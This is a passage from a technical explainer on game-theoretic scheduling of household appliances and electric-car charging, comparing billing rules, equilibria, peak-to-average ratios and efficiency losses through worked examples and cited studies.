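When loads differ in size, the limit is (3 + √5) ÷ 2, or about 2.618, according to *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing* (2020). This limit also covers fixed loads, which can be treated as players with only one choice, and long runs at constant power. The result is for hourly prices proportional to load, but it also applies to daily-share billing if each household has one appliance. As shown earlier, an appliance's bill under the hourly tariff rises and falls with the total cost,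 so both billing methods have the same equilibria.

### Large numbers of electric cars

These worst-case limits are pessimistic for large groups of similar loads. Beaude and colleagues simulated between 1 and 20 cars that each had to charge without interruption for three to five of 10 slots, with no other demand and a quadratic cost. The ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the minimum cost generally fell towards 1 as the number of cars grew, with rises and falls that depended on how well the charging time fitted into the 10 slots.

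Beaude and colleagues also studied a version with so many cars that no single one affects the total load. If all cars have the same charging time and window, and the other demand meets certain conditions, this version has no loss. They did not prove that the loss vanishes as a finite group of cars grows, but their simulations suggest it does.

*On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) bounds the loss at equilibrium for divisible charging. Each car pays an hourly price that depends on the cars' average demand plus other demand. If the price is proportional to this sum or to a power of it, the price of anarchy exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of cars, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of cars grows. For other prices that depend only on demand in the same hour, the loss can persist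 however many cars there are.

The loss in that model comes from the billing rule, because divisible loads under daily-share billing have no loss at equilibrium, however many cars there are. So the result can't show how quickly the loss from indivisible appliances disappears.

### Why savings do not reveal the loss

Many simulations compare an equilibrium with unscheduled demand rather than with the best schedule. In Barbato and colleagues' simulation of 20 identical homes, letting the appliances schedule themselves lowered the peak by up to 22% compared with fixed start times. Bills fell by about 11% when the permitted windows were short and 22% when they were long. The savings were similar for groups of 5, 20 and 50 homes.

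The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a peak reduction of up to 55%, but this comes from comparing homes with varied time windows to homes with identical ones. Both groups use the scheduling system, and varied windows spread demand over more of the day, so the figure does not measure the benefit of scheduling.

A 22% reduction from unscheduled demand doesn't show how close the equilibrium is to the best possible schedule. Suppose the unscheduled peak is 100 kW and the equilibrium peak is 78 kW. If no schedule can achieve a lower peak than 78 kW, nothing is lost, but if the lowest achievable peak is 60 kW, the equilibrium peak is 30% higher than it needs to be.

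Even a poor equilibrium can reduce the peak substantially. If all four households in the earlier example start in the same slot, the peak is 16 kWh. At a poor equilibrium it is 10 kWh, a reduction of 37.5%, compared with 8 kWh for a flat schedule.

The earlier finding that bills are almost the same whether single appliances or whole homes do the scheduling doesn't measure the loss either, because both methods stop at an equilibrium, and the bills at both could be well above the minimum. To measure the loss, Barbato and colleagues would have needed the cheapest schedule, the schedule with the lowest peak, or at least a lower bound on the cost or peak of any schedule. The average load is one such bound for the peak, but it may be far below any achievable peak when fixed loads and narrow windows make demand uneven.

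## Does the cheapest schedule have the lowest peak?

The cheapest schedule does not always have the lowest peak. In the four-household game it does, because the poor equilibrium costs more and has a higher peak than the flat schedule. In other games, a schedule that costs slightly more has a lower peak than the cheapest one. Helping households find a better equilibrium does not solve that problem, because daily-share billing rewards them for lowering the total cost, not the peak.

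### The 50 scenarios of 2010

Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues compared the schedule with the lowest total cost to a schedule with the lowest PAR in each of 50 simulated scenarios with divisible loads.

| | Average PAR | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 2.3439 | $51.83 |
| Lowest cost | 1.8325 | $41.65 |
| Lowest PAR | 1.8315 | $48.04 |

The two schedules had the same PAR in 32 scenarios. In the other 18, minimising the PAR directly gave a lower value. The average difference was only 0.05%.

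The cost column overstates the cost of a low peak. Many schedules can share the same lowest peak, as noted in the 2010 article, and a program that minimises only the peak may return any of them. In the 32 scenarios where the PARs matched, the cheapest schedule already had the lowest peak, so the low peak cost nothing extra. Schedules also tie for the lowest peak in the two-household counterexample from Najy and colleagues, where three of the nine share the lowest PAR of 1.43 but range in cost from 40.25 to 46.25 cents.

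The 18 mismatches are possible because the 2010 cost function was 0.3 × L² cents by day and 0.2 × L² cents at night. Suppose households can divide 5 kWh of load freely between one daytime slot and one night slot. The cheapest split is 2 kWh by day and 3 kWh at night, which costs 3 cents and has a PAR of 1.2. An even split of 2.5 kWh each has a PAR of 1 but costs 3.125 cents.

If every load could run at any hour under this tariff, the cheapest schedule would put 1.5 times as much load in each of the eight night hours as in each of the 16 daytime hours, giving a PAR of 9/7, or about 1.29. The 2010 simulation with 90% shiftable load had a PAR of about 1.35, which is not much higher, so the tariff may cause much of the remaining unevenness. In the 50 scenarios, only about half the load was shiftable, and fixed evening loads probably set the peak in most of them, regardless of the scheduler's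 goal.

### When cost and peak agree

With divisible loads and the same strictly convex cost function in every slot, the cheapest schedule always has the lowest peak. In the cheapest schedule, no appliance can shift energy from a slot with the highest total load to a less crowded one, because shifting a little would lower the total cost. Each appliance therefore uses as little energy in the peak slots as its window and power limits allow. Every other schedule puts at least as much total energy in those slots, so its peak is at least as high.

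Schoot Uiterkamp (2022), in *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*, proves a more general result. It concerns sets of possible load profiles known as base polyhedra. In such a set, the day's total is fixed and the combined load in any group of slots A is at most f(A), where the limits satisfy

f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B)

for all groups A and B. Over a base polyhedron, a single profile minimises every convex cost that treats all slots alike, and the peak is one such cost. This remains true whatever fixed load is added to the profile. Among closed and bounded convex sets, only base polyhedra have this property for every fixed load. The total loads that divisible appliances can produce in the 2010 model form a set of this kind.

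In a whole-number version of the result, the cheapest schedule also has the lowest peak when the loads are identical, use 1 kWh each and run for one slot, even if their windows are restricted. Households can still stop at a poor equilibrium in such a game, as in the 11-slot example.

When indivisible loads differ in size, there may be no schedule with both the lowest cost and the lowest peak. According to *All-Norm Load Balancing in Graph Streams via the Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2023), there is always a single assignment of jobs to machines that is within a factor of two of the best for every ℓₚ norm, a family of measures that includes the peak and the square root of the sum of squared loads. For one-slot appliances with C(L) = L², some schedule therefore has both at most twice the lowest peak and at most four times the lowest cost.

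### An appliance that runs for two hours

When an appliance must run for several consecutive slots, the cheapest schedule may not have the lowest peak, even if only one appliance is left to schedule. Suppose the other loads in four one-hour slots are 0, 6, 4 and 4 kWh, and a 3 kW appliance has to run for two consecutive hours. Each slot costs C(L) = L² cents, where L is its total load in kWh. The appliance can start in any of the first three slots.

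| Start | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3, 4 (kWh) | Total cost | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3, 9, 4, 4 | 122¢ | 1.8 |
| Slot 2 | 0, 9, 7, 4 | 146¢ | 1.8 |
| Slot 3 | 0, 6, 7, 7 | 134¢ | 1.4 |

The cheapest start is slot 1, where the appliance adds to the existing peak. Starting in slot 3 would lower the peak from 9 to 7 kWh but raise the total cost by 12 cents. Under daily-share billing, the household therefore chooses slot 1. This is the only equilibrium, so the schedule with the lowest peak is not one. Hourly-share billing leads to the same choice if the household has no other loads, because starting in slot 1 would cost it 36 cents and starting in slot 3 would cost it 42 cents.

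Under a quadratic cost, running an appliance of w kW in slots with existing loads L₁ and L₂ adds

2w × (L₁ + L₂) + 2w²

to the total cost. Only the sum of the existing loads matters. Slots 1 and 2 have 6 kWh between them and slots 3 and 4 have 8, so the empty first hour more than makes up for the crowded second one.

If the appliance's 6 kWh could be divided freely among the slots, with the same 3 kW limit, the cheapest schedule would also have the lowest possible peak. It would put 3 kWh in slot 1 and 1.5 kWh in each of slots 3 and 4, giving totals of 3, 6, 5.5 and 5.5 kWh, a cost of 105.5 cents and a PAR of 1.2. The peak could not be lower because slot 2 has 6 kWh even without the appliance.

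In the indivisible example, the price of stability for the peak is 9/7, or 1.29, which is the peak at the best equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable peak. For one-slot loads that can use any slot, it is always 1. If the loads in slots 3 and 4 were 3.1 kWh instead of 4, the appliance would still start in slot 1, and the ratio would rise to 9/6.1, or 1.48. For a single appliance that runs for d slots under a quadratic cost, the ratio cannot exceed 2 − 1/d, which is 1.5 for a two-hour run.

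### Would a steeper cost function help?

A steeper cost function penalises the highest load more heavily, but in this example a cubic function is not steep enough.

| Cost function | Cost with a start in slot 1 (peak 9 kWh) | Cost with a start in slot 3 (peak 7 kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| L² | 122 | 134 |
| L³ | 884 | 902 |
| L⁴ | 7,154 | 6,098 |

The order changes at an exponent of about 3.1. With a fourth-power cost, the household would choose slot 3 and the peak would be as low as possible.

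No single exponent works for every game. Suppose the cost is Lᵖ and the day has H slots. If P is the peak of the cheapest schedule and P\* the lowest achievable peak, the peak slot alone costs Pᵖ, while a schedule with the lowest peak costs at most H × P\*ᵖ in total. Therefore

P ≤ H^(1/p) × P\*

For a day of 24 slots, this bound guarantees a peak within 10% of the lowest possible only when p is at least 34. A cost function that steep would be very different from the quadratic cost of a thermal power plant. Instead of raising the exponent, a utility could change the billing rule to charge for the peak itself.

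Kim, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Atomic Scheduling of Appliance Energy Consumption in Residential Smart Grid*, come close to showing how often real appliances create this conflict. They scheduled indivisible dishwashers, washing machines, dryers and electric cars that run for two to four hours, using the 2010 day and night costs. They treated minimum cost and minimum PAR as separate problems and compared each solution with its own optimum. This comparison tests their method but does not show how high the peak is at the cheapest schedule.

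Their work also shows how hard the comparison would be. With 10 appliances there were about 2.3 × 10¹³ possible schedules, and checking them all to find the cheapest took 105.2 hours on a 20-core workstation. Their approximate method took 23.3 seconds. It starts by treating each appliance as if it could run partly at several start times, which gives a lower bound on the cost or the PAR. The bound was less accurate for the PAR, because spreading the appliances out lowers the peak load.

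### A costlier equilibrium with a lower peak

An equilibrium with a higher cost can be better for the grid if it has a lower peak. Adding a slot at the start of the day in the two-hour example gives fixed loads of 1, 0, 6, 4 and 4 kWh. Household A has the 3 kW appliance and can run it for two consecutive hours within slots 2 to 5. Household B has a 3 kWh load that runs for one hour in slot 1 or 2. The cost is again L² cents.

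| Choices | Total load in slots 1 to 5 (kWh) | Total cost | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in slots 2 and 3, B in slot 1 | 4, 3, 9, 4, 4 | 138¢ | 1.88 |
| A in slots 4 and 5, B in slot 2 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 7 | 144¢ | 1.46 |

Both schedules are equilibria under daily-share billing, since any change by one household alone would raise the total cost to at least 150 cents. The costlier equilibrium has the lowest possible peak. If the households moved together to the cheaper one, their bills would fall by about 4%, but the peak would rise from 7 to 9 kWh.

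### When households prefer certain hours

Preferences about when to use power can remove all the low-peak equilibria. This happens in the version of the two-household game by Najy and colleagues in which slot 1 is worth 3 cents to each household and slot 2 is worth 1 cent. Each household pays 2 cents if they share a slot and 1 cent if they don't. The table gives each household's value minus its bill, with A's first.

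| | B runs in slot 1 | B runs in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A runs in slot 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| A runs in slot 2 | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If B is in slot 1, A gets 1 cent in slot 1 and nothing in slot 2. If B is in slot 2, A gets 2 cents in slot 1 and loses 1 cent in slot 2. The same holds for B, so both choose slot 1 and the PAR is 2.

Najy and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what the scheme is meant to achieve. That is true of the peak, but the households lose nothing in this example. Their combined benefit is 2 cents whether they share slot 1 or use different slots, because the extra value of the popular slot exactly offsets the extra cost.

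With a weaker preference, crowding does make them worse off. If slot 1 is worth 2.5 cents instead of 3, each household still prefers it whatever the other does, but their combined benefit is 1 cent if they share it and 1.5 cents if they spread out. A household that moves from slot 2 to join the other in slot 1 adds 2 cents to the total cost but pays only half of that. In general, both households choose slot 1 when each values it over 1 cent more than slot 2, but sharing it maximizes their combined benefit only when the difference is at least 2 cents.

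Smets sees an advantage in letting households state such preferences, since a household that wants a particular hour would have less reason to pretend its load is fixed. But he warns that the PAR could rise if preferred hours are too cheap, and that richer households might always get the best ones. He also notes that a preference affects scheduling only if it depends on time. A game proposed by Fadlullah and colleagues in 2013 includes a "value of energy" that depends only on a household's total daily use. Rescheduling does not change that total, so the term does not affect anyone's choice.

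### How much preferences raise the peak

Jacquot and colleagues calculated the effect for divisible loads. A household minimises (1 − α) times its bill plus α times its discomfort, measured as before by the squared distance from its preferred schedule. At α = 0 only the bill matters, and at α = 1 only comfort does. With a peak slot, an off-peak slot and C(L) = L², the load in the peak slot under daily-share billing is

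E ÷ 2 + α × D ÷ 2

where E is the total energy and D is the amount by which the households' preferred load in the peak slot exceeds that in the off-peak slot. The formula applies as long as the households' preferences are not too different. The peak rises in a straight line from a flat load to the one households would choose if electricity were free.

Under hourly-share billing, α in this formula becomes

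φ = 2α ÷ ((1 + α) + (1 − α) × N)

where N is the number of households. The table applies both formulas to households that each have 1 kWh to use and would like to use all of it in the peak slot.

| Weight on comfort (α) | PAR, daily shares | PAR, hourly shares, 5 households | PAR, hourly shares, 30 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
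| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Daily-share billing does worse because a household pays only a small part of the cost its own comfort adds. If 30 equal households share the bill, one that insists on the peak slot pays a thirtieth of the cost it adds. Relative to cost, its discomfort therefore counts 30 times as much in its decision as it would if the schedule were chosen to minimise everyone's bills and discomfort together.

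Jacquot and colleagues simulated 30 electric-car owners in Texas, treating each car's historical charging times as its owner's preferred schedule. Under daily-share billing, the combined cost of bills and discomfort, averaged over 31 days, was up to 12.2% above the minimum. The largest excess occurred at α = 0.06, when owners gave only slight weight to comfort. Under hourly-share billing, the excess never went above 0.15%. These percentages measure cost rather than peak load, but the total load on one January day did vary by more than 15% as α changed.

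Other researchers have asked people how far they would shift their appliance use. Fanitabasi and Pournaras (2020), in *Appliance-Level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-Technical Smart Grid Optimization*, used a smartphone app to collect each user's preferred start times and how many minutes earlier or later they would accept. A user who accepts 30 minutes either way gives the scheduler 61 possible start times, one for each minute. Greater flexibility lowered demand peaks significantly, and the oven had the largest potential of any appliance to lower them.

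Their software agents cooperate to choose the schedules, so the result does not show what self-interested households would do. The agents also minimise the variance of total demand as a stand-in for the peak. Because the day's total energy is fixed, this is the same as minimising the sum of squared loads, so in the two-hour example they too would start the appliance in slot 1 and leave the peak at 9 kWh.

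## Do other billing rules remove the poor equilibria?

Hourly-share billing, the main alternative to the daily-share rule, is fairer. With divisible loads, it leads to a single equilibrium close to the cheapest schedule. But poor equilibria remain when appliances are indivisible, and households may then disagree about which equilibrium is best. Charging for the peak does not reliably remove poor equilibria either.

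### A fairer way to split the bill

Baharlouei and colleagues argue for the hourly rule using an example with three households and four slots. Household 1 needs 10 kWh and can use it only in slot 1. Household 2 needs 10 kWh and can divide it between slots 1 and 2. Household 3 needs 12.5 kWh and can use any slot. A load of L kWh costs 0.01L² + 2L dollars in slots 1 and 2, and 0.03L² + L dollars in slots 3 and 4.

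| | Daily-share billing | Hourly-share billing | Fair benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1's bill | $17.49 | $21.25 | $21.31 |
| Household 2's bill | $17.49 | $20.87 | $20.82 |
| Household 3's bill | $21.86 | $14.84 | $14.71 |
| Total cost | $56.84 | $56.97 | $56.84 |
| Load in slots 1 to 4 (kWh) | 10, 10, 6.25, 6.25 | 12.5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.25 | 10, 10, 6.25, 6.25 |

Under daily shares, households 1 and 2 pay the same because they use the same amount of energy, although household 2 is more flexible. Household 3 pays the most, even though it accepts any slot and ends up in the cheap ones. Hourly shares reverse this.

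The benchmark measures how much each household adds to the cost. For each one, Baharlouei and colleagues take the lowest total cost with all three households and subtract the lowest total cost without that household. The differences, $21.50, $21.00 and $14.84, add up to slightly more than the total cost, so the benchmark scales them down. A utility could not easily bill this way, because it would have to know every household's needs and solve the scheduling problem again with each household left out.

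The fairness index adds up the gaps between each household's share of the bills and its share under the benchmark, so 0 is perfectly fair. In the example it is 0.2515 for daily shares and 0.0038 for hourly shares. In simulations with 20 households and 24 slots, the average index fell from 0.171 to 0.046, and the total cost stayed within 1% of the minimum.

Chen and colleagues give a similar comparison from their simulation. Under the hourly rule, a household that used 19.99 kWh paid about 1% more than one that used 20.63 kWh, because it used more of its energy at peak times.

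Jacquot and colleagues point out that the hourly rule also gives households a reason to accept wider time windows. Under daily shares, most of the saving from a wider window would go to the other households.

The fairer bills have a drawback in the three-household example. Household 2 moves 2.5 kWh into slot 1, which household 1 already uses. Household 2 saves 12.5 cents overall because the move lowers the price of the 7.5 kWh it leaves in slot 2, but household 1 pays 25 cents more. The total cost rises by only 0.2%, but the peak rises from 10 to 12.5 kWh and the PAR from 1.23 to 1.54.

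### A single equilibrium for divisible loads

Two households that each divide 2 kWh between two slots have infinitely many equilibria under daily shares, but only one under hourly shares. Suppose C(L) = L² cents, household A puts all its load in slot 1, and household B puts all its load in slot 2. Each pays 4 cents. Under hourly shares, if A moves 0.5 kWh to slot 2, its bill falls to 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.5 cents, so it moves even though the total load becomes uneven. In the only equilibrium, each household uses 1 kWh in each slot.

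The difference is that a household's bill now depends on its own load in a slot as well as on the total. With C(L) = L², household n's bill rises at the rate Lₕ + xₙₕ as it adds load in slot h. Take any two different sets of schedules, and write ΔLₕ and Δxₙₕ for the differences between them. With all weights equal to 1, the sum in Rosen's condition is

−Σₕ (ΔLₕ)² − Σₙ Σₕ (Δxₙₕ)²

Under daily shares, the corresponding sum could be zero, but here the second term makes it negative even when the slot totals match. Rosen's theorem therefore applies, and each household's hourly load is unique at equilibrium.

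Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when the price per kilowatt-hour is aLᵇ + c and the exponent b is below 3 + 4 ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of households. With 50 households, the limit is about 3.08. Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017) remove this limit in *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management*, proving uniqueness for any smooth unit price that is convex and strictly increasing in the slot's load.

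Households still need a way to find this equilibrium. Chen and colleagues propose three procedures in which each household takes small steps that would lower its bill, instead of jumping to its best response. In the first, a central unit broadcasts the total load after each step. In the other two, households estimate the average load by exchanging messages with their neighbours, either all at once or in random pairs. All three converge if the exponent is below the limit. In their simulation of 50 households, the PAR fell from 2.32 to 1.62, and the total cost was almost at the minimum.

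Convergence of ordinary best responses has been proved for fewer price functions. Jacquot and colleagues show that households taking turns converge to the equilibrium when the unit price is linear. After k rounds, their distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by √k, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. Convergence was much faster in their simulations. They left open whether households converge when prices are nonlinear and there are more than two households. Paccagnan and colleagues note that the game generally has no potential function under nonlinear prices, so the usual proof does not apply.

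The equilibrium is usually not quite the cheapest schedule. Suppose the unit price in a slot is α + βL, where α is now the fixed part of the price, and let M be the highest flexible load possible in that slot. Define q = 1 + α ÷ (βM), and use the slot where q is smallest. Provided the slots' price functions are not too different, Jacquot and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most

½ × (1 + √(1 + 1/q²) + 1/(2q))

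This is about 1.46 when α is zero and approaches 1 as α grows. If the price hardly depends on load, one household's choices hardly affect the others.

Jacquot and colleagues also simulated 30 owners of electric cars in Texas for 31 days. Charging cost $1,075.20 at the equilibrium, 1.7% more than the minimum of $1,056.80, and $1,257.20 without scheduling. Poor forecasts raised the cost more than selfish scheduling did. When the owners' meters computed the equilibrium only once a day, using a forecast of the fixed loads, the cost was $1,231.60. Recomputing it every hour lowered the cost to $1,131.10.

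### Indivisible appliances still have poor equilibria

Hourly billing removes neither equilibrium of the two-household, three-slot game by Najy and colleagues. As before, (1, 3) means that household 1 runs its shiftable load in slot 1 and household 2 runs its own in slot 3.

| Choices | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) | Total cost | Household 1's hourly-share bill | Household 2's hourly-share bill |
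|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3, 5, 2.5 | 40.25¢ | 9.00¢ | 31.25¢ |
| (3, 1) | 3.5, 5, 2 | 41.25¢ | 7.50¢ | 33.75¢ |

Neither household moves from (3, 1). Household 1 would pay 16.50 cents if it moved to slot 1 and 17.50 cents if it moved to slot 2. Household 2 would pay 36.25 cents if it moved to slot 3 and 56.25 cents if it moved to slot 2.

Under daily shares, both households prefer (1, 3). Under hourly shares, each household prefers the schedule that gives it the empty slot to itself, which is (3, 1) for household 1 and (1, 3) for household 2. Household 1 would therefore refuse a joint move to the cheaper schedule, (1, 3), unless household 2 compensated it.

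Smets finds the same disagreement under his steeper tariff and suggests choosing the equilibrium with the lower total cost. Household 1 would then pay 27 cents instead of about 20.

Disagreement also matters if households play the game every day. Najy and colleagues point out that households responding only to the current schedules may keep switching between poor outcomes. A household could also insist on its favourite outcome until the others accept it.

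As shown earlier, the two billing rules have the same equilibria when C(L) = L² and each household has a single one-slot load. The four-household game with loads of 5, 5, 3 and 3 kWh therefore still has both poor equilibria. The hourly rule even gives households C and D a reason to keep them, because each pays 18 cents when the slots have 10 and 6 kWh but 24 cents when the load is flat.

Hourly billing can remove a poor equilibrium when a household has other loads. Suppose household A also has a fixed load of 2 kWh in slot 1, and a fifth household has a fixed load of 2 kWh in slot 2. A and B run their 5 kWh loads in slot 1, while C and D run their 3 kWh loads in slot 2.

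| | Loads in the two slots (kWh) | Total cost | A's hourly-share bill | C's hourly-share bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 8 | 208¢ | 84¢ | 24¢ |
| A moves to slot 2 | 7, 13 | 218¢ | 79¢ | 39¢ |
| C moves to slot 1 | 10, 10 | 200¢ | 70¢ | 30¢ |

Under daily shares, A would not move, because moving raises the total cost. Under hourly shares, A moves to make its own fixed load cheaper, and C's response then flattens the total load. But if A and B start in slot 2, and C and D in slot 1, the same incentive keeps A where it is. The loads stay at 8 and 12 kWh, so one poor equilibrium remains.

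The same incentive can also make households leave the cheapest schedule, as in Smets's earlier example, so that schedule is not always an equilibrium under the hourly rule.

### Sharing a charge for the highest load

A utility that wants a low peak could charge for the peak directly. Suppose each household pays a fixed share of a charge proportional to the highest load in any slot. All households then want the lowest possible peak. In the earlier example of a two-hour appliance, the household would choose the start time that gives a peak of 7 kWh instead of 9.

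But a shared peak charge can create poor equilibria even when loads are divisible. Suppose household A divides 2 kWh between slots 1 and 2, and household B divides 2 kWh between slots 2 and 3.

| | A's load in slots 1, 2 (kWh) | B's load in slots 2, 3 (kWh) | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor equilibrium | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 |
| Worst equilibrium | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
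| Best schedule | 1.33, 0.67 | 0.67, 1.33 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |

At the first equilibrium, A cannot lower the peak, because any load it takes out of one full slot goes into the other. B can move load from slot 2 to slot 3, but slot 1 stays at 1.5 kWh, so B's bill does not change. The same reasoning applies at the worst equilibrium, where the peak is 50% higher than necessary.

The 2010 proof of optimality does not cover this charge because the highest load is neither smooth nor strictly convex in the schedules. Under the quadratic cost, B would save money by evening out slots 2 and 3, and A could then even out slots 1 and 2. Adding even a small quadratic charge to the peak charge would have the same effect here.

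When each household has one indivisible load that runs for one slot, and every slot has the same convex cost, a shared peak charge removes none of the daily-share equilibria. A household can lower the peak only by moving from the fullest slot to one that stays below the old peak. That move would also lower the total cost, so no such move exists at a daily-share equilibrium. The peak charge can also add equilibria, because households outside the fullest slot have no reason to spread out.

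### Charging for use at the peak

Under a coincident-peak charge, each customer pays for its demand when the whole system's demand is highest. Texas uses a version based on four peak hours, which determine charges in the following year. These charges can make up as much as 30% of an organisation's monthly bill, according to *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (Chen and Xu, 2025).

Chen and Xu analyse a game with two consumers, two periods and divisible loads. A consumer that shifts x kWh between the periods pays

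π × (its demand in the peak period) + αx²

where π is the charge per kilowatt-hour and αx² now represents the inconvenience of shifting. A consumer never finds it worthwhile to shift more than π ÷ (2α). It can flatten its own demand by shifting half the difference between its demands in the two periods. The game has a single equilibrium, which takes one of three forms:

- **Concave game:** Shifting is so costly that the two consumers together cannot even out the total. Each shifts π ÷ (2α), and the peak stays in the same period.
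- **Quasiconcave game:** Each consumer can afford to flatten its own demand and does so.
- **Non-concave game:** The consumers can flatten the total together, but at least one cannot afford to flatten its own demand. One consumer shifts as much as is worthwhile for it, and the other shifts the rest.

In all three cases, the peak equals the one a central planner would choose to minimise the charges and the inconvenience. But the consumers may suffer more inconvenience than necessary. Suppose consumer A uses 1 kWh in period 1 and 3 kWh in period 2, while B does the reverse. The total is already flat at 4 kWh, so a planner would shift nothing. But A would gain if period 1 became the peak, and B would gain if period 2 did. With π = 10 cents and α = 2 cents, each shifts 1 kWh and ends up with 2 kWh in each period. The peak is still 4 kWh, but the total cost has risen from 40 to 44 cents.

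Chen and Xu prove that the price of anarchy is 1 in the concave game. With the same charge, average demand and shifting costs, the price of anarchy is highest in the quasiconcave game, where both consumers can flatten their own demand, so greater flexibility can increase the efficiency loss. The loss also grows as the difference between the consumers' marginal shifting costs increases.

Part of the analysis extends to more consumers, but still with two periods. The equilibrium remains unique in the concave and quasiconcave games, and consumers can still flatten the total load in the non-concave game.

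These results do not hold for indivisible loads. In the four-household example, A and B share the peak slot, which totals 10 kWh, and each pays for 5 kWh. If either moved to the other slot, the total there would rise to 11 kWh, making it the new peak, and the household that moved would still pay for 5 kWh. C and D already pay nothing, so the poor schedule remains an equilibrium.

### Does it pay to misreport?

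Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues argue that no household can lower its bill by announcing a false load while the meters set their schedules. If honest reports lead to the lowest possible total cost, a false report cannot reduce it, and under daily shares the household that lied pays part of any increase.

Najy and colleagues reply that a household can keep its preferred hour by declaring a shiftable load fixed, which makes the other households' meters schedule their loads around it. The two papers disagree because the 2010 argument assumes households care only about their bills, while the 2013 reply assumes they also care about when their appliances run.

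In the game with two slots and one 1 kWh load per household, suppose A values slot 1 at 0.5 cents more than slot 2. If A reports honestly, the procedure may put its load in either slot, and A pays 1 cent either way. If A falsely declares its load fixed in slot 1, B's meter chooses slot 2. A's bill stays at 1 cent, as the 2010 argument implies, but A is sure to get slot 1. If B has the same preference and tells the same lie, both loads run in slot 1 and each household pays 2 cents.

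With indivisible loads, a household can lower its bill by lying even if it has no preference about timing. Suppose honest reports would leave the two households from the three-slot game at (3, 1), the costlier equilibrium. Household 1 could declare its shiftable load fixed in slot 1, and household 2 would respond by choosing slot 3. Under daily shares, both households would then pay less.

Under hourly shares, household 1 has the opposite incentive. If honest reports would lead to (1, 3), it can declare its load fixed in slot 3, which makes slot 1 the best choice for household 2. Household 1 then pays 7.50 cents instead of 9, household 2 pays 2.50 cents more, and the total cost rises by 1 cent.

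## Can another procedure reach the better equilibria?

Several procedures can do better than households taking turns to play best responses, but none guarantees the cheapest schedule for a large game in a reasonable time. Minimising the total cost is NP-hard when appliances differ in power and running time, as Liu, Liu and Wong explain in *Non-preemptive Scheduling in a Smart Grid Model* (2016). Fast exact methods exist for simpler cases, such as appliances that all use 1 kWh in a single slot.

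### Placing the large loads first

Najy and colleagues suggest that the utility should schedule every load above a certain size. It would solve this smaller problem and pass the result to the households, which would then play the game with their remaining loads. They expect the small loads to fill the gaps with less risk of overshooting, but they do not test the idea.

The procedure works in the four-household example, where A and B have 5 kWh loads and C and D have 3 kWh loads. With a threshold of 4 kWh, the utility schedules A and B in different slots, because that costs 50 cents instead of 100. If C and D then shared a slot, the gap between the slots would be 6 kWh and either of them would move, so every remaining equilibrium is flat, with 8 kWh in each slot.

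The same two large loads led to the poor equilibrium earlier, when all four households started in slot 1 and the largest moved first. A and B both left that slot to avoid the small loads in it. Here the day is empty when they start choosing slots, so B only has to avoid A's load.

The threshold also limits the peak if all slots have the same cost function and each small load runs for one slot and can use any slot. As shown earlier, a peak slot that contains a small load exceeds the average by less than that load. So with an average of 10 kWh per slot and a threshold of 1 kWh, the PAR stays below 1.1 unless the peak slot contains only fixed loads and loads that the utility placed.

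But placing large loads first can also rule out the best schedule. In the five-household game with loads of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 kWh, the only flat arrangement puts the 7 and 8 kWh loads together. A utility that scheduled those two first would separate them. The three other equilibria would remain, with peaks of 16 or 17 kWh instead of 15.

If the utility places every load, from largest to smallest and always in the emptiest slot, the peak is at most 4/3 − 1/(3m) times the lowest achievable, where m is the number of slots. Ronald Graham proved this limit for one-slot loads in 1969. With 24 slots it is 1.32, compared with 1.92 for the worst equilibrium. The proof uses the size w of the last load placed in the peak slot. That slot was the emptiest at the time, so the peak is at most the average load per slot plus w × (m − 1) ÷ m. If w is at most a third of the lowest achievable peak, the limit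 follows. If w is larger, no slot in the best schedule can hold three loads of that size, and placing loads by size then achieves the lowest peak.

The utility has to know about the large loads and control them, so it learns, for example, who owns an electric car and when the car is at home. But the central problem becomes smaller. If 20 of the 200 loads in the largest simulation by Najy and colleagues were above the threshold, the number of possible schedules would fall from 10²⁷⁶ to about 4 × 10²⁷, which is still more than the utility could check.

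### Trades and fresh starts

Two households can escape an equilibrium that neither can leave alone. Their meters can look for such trades using only the hourly totals they already exchange:

1. When best responses have stopped, one meter announces a provisional move, even if it raises the total cost.
2. One other meter replies with its best response to the new totals.
3. If the total cost is now lower than before step 1, both changes stand. Otherwise, both meters cancel them.
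4. The process ends when no pair of households can lower the total cost.

At the poor equilibrium of the four-household game, A moves provisionally and C replies, completing the trade described earlier. This trade shifts only 2 kWh overall and flattens the load. If B replies instead, B keeps its current schedule, so A cancels its move and tries another partner.

Each accepted pair lowers the total cost, so the process must stop and cannot end at a higher cost than it started. Both partners gain from this trade under daily-share billing, but C would refuse it under hourly-share billing.

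Checking pairs of loads takes more computing. With 200 loads and 24 start times, a full round covers about 10.5 million joint changes, compared with 4,600 single moves. Checking groups of three would add about 16 billion.

Coordinated moves by pairs of households can also stop short of the optimum. In the 11-slot example with restricted windows, moves by one or two households can reduce the cost from 21 to 13 cents, leaving 2 kWh in slot 6 and nothing in slot 11. Reaching the flat schedule, which costs 11 cents, then requires three households to move at once, each taking the place of the next.

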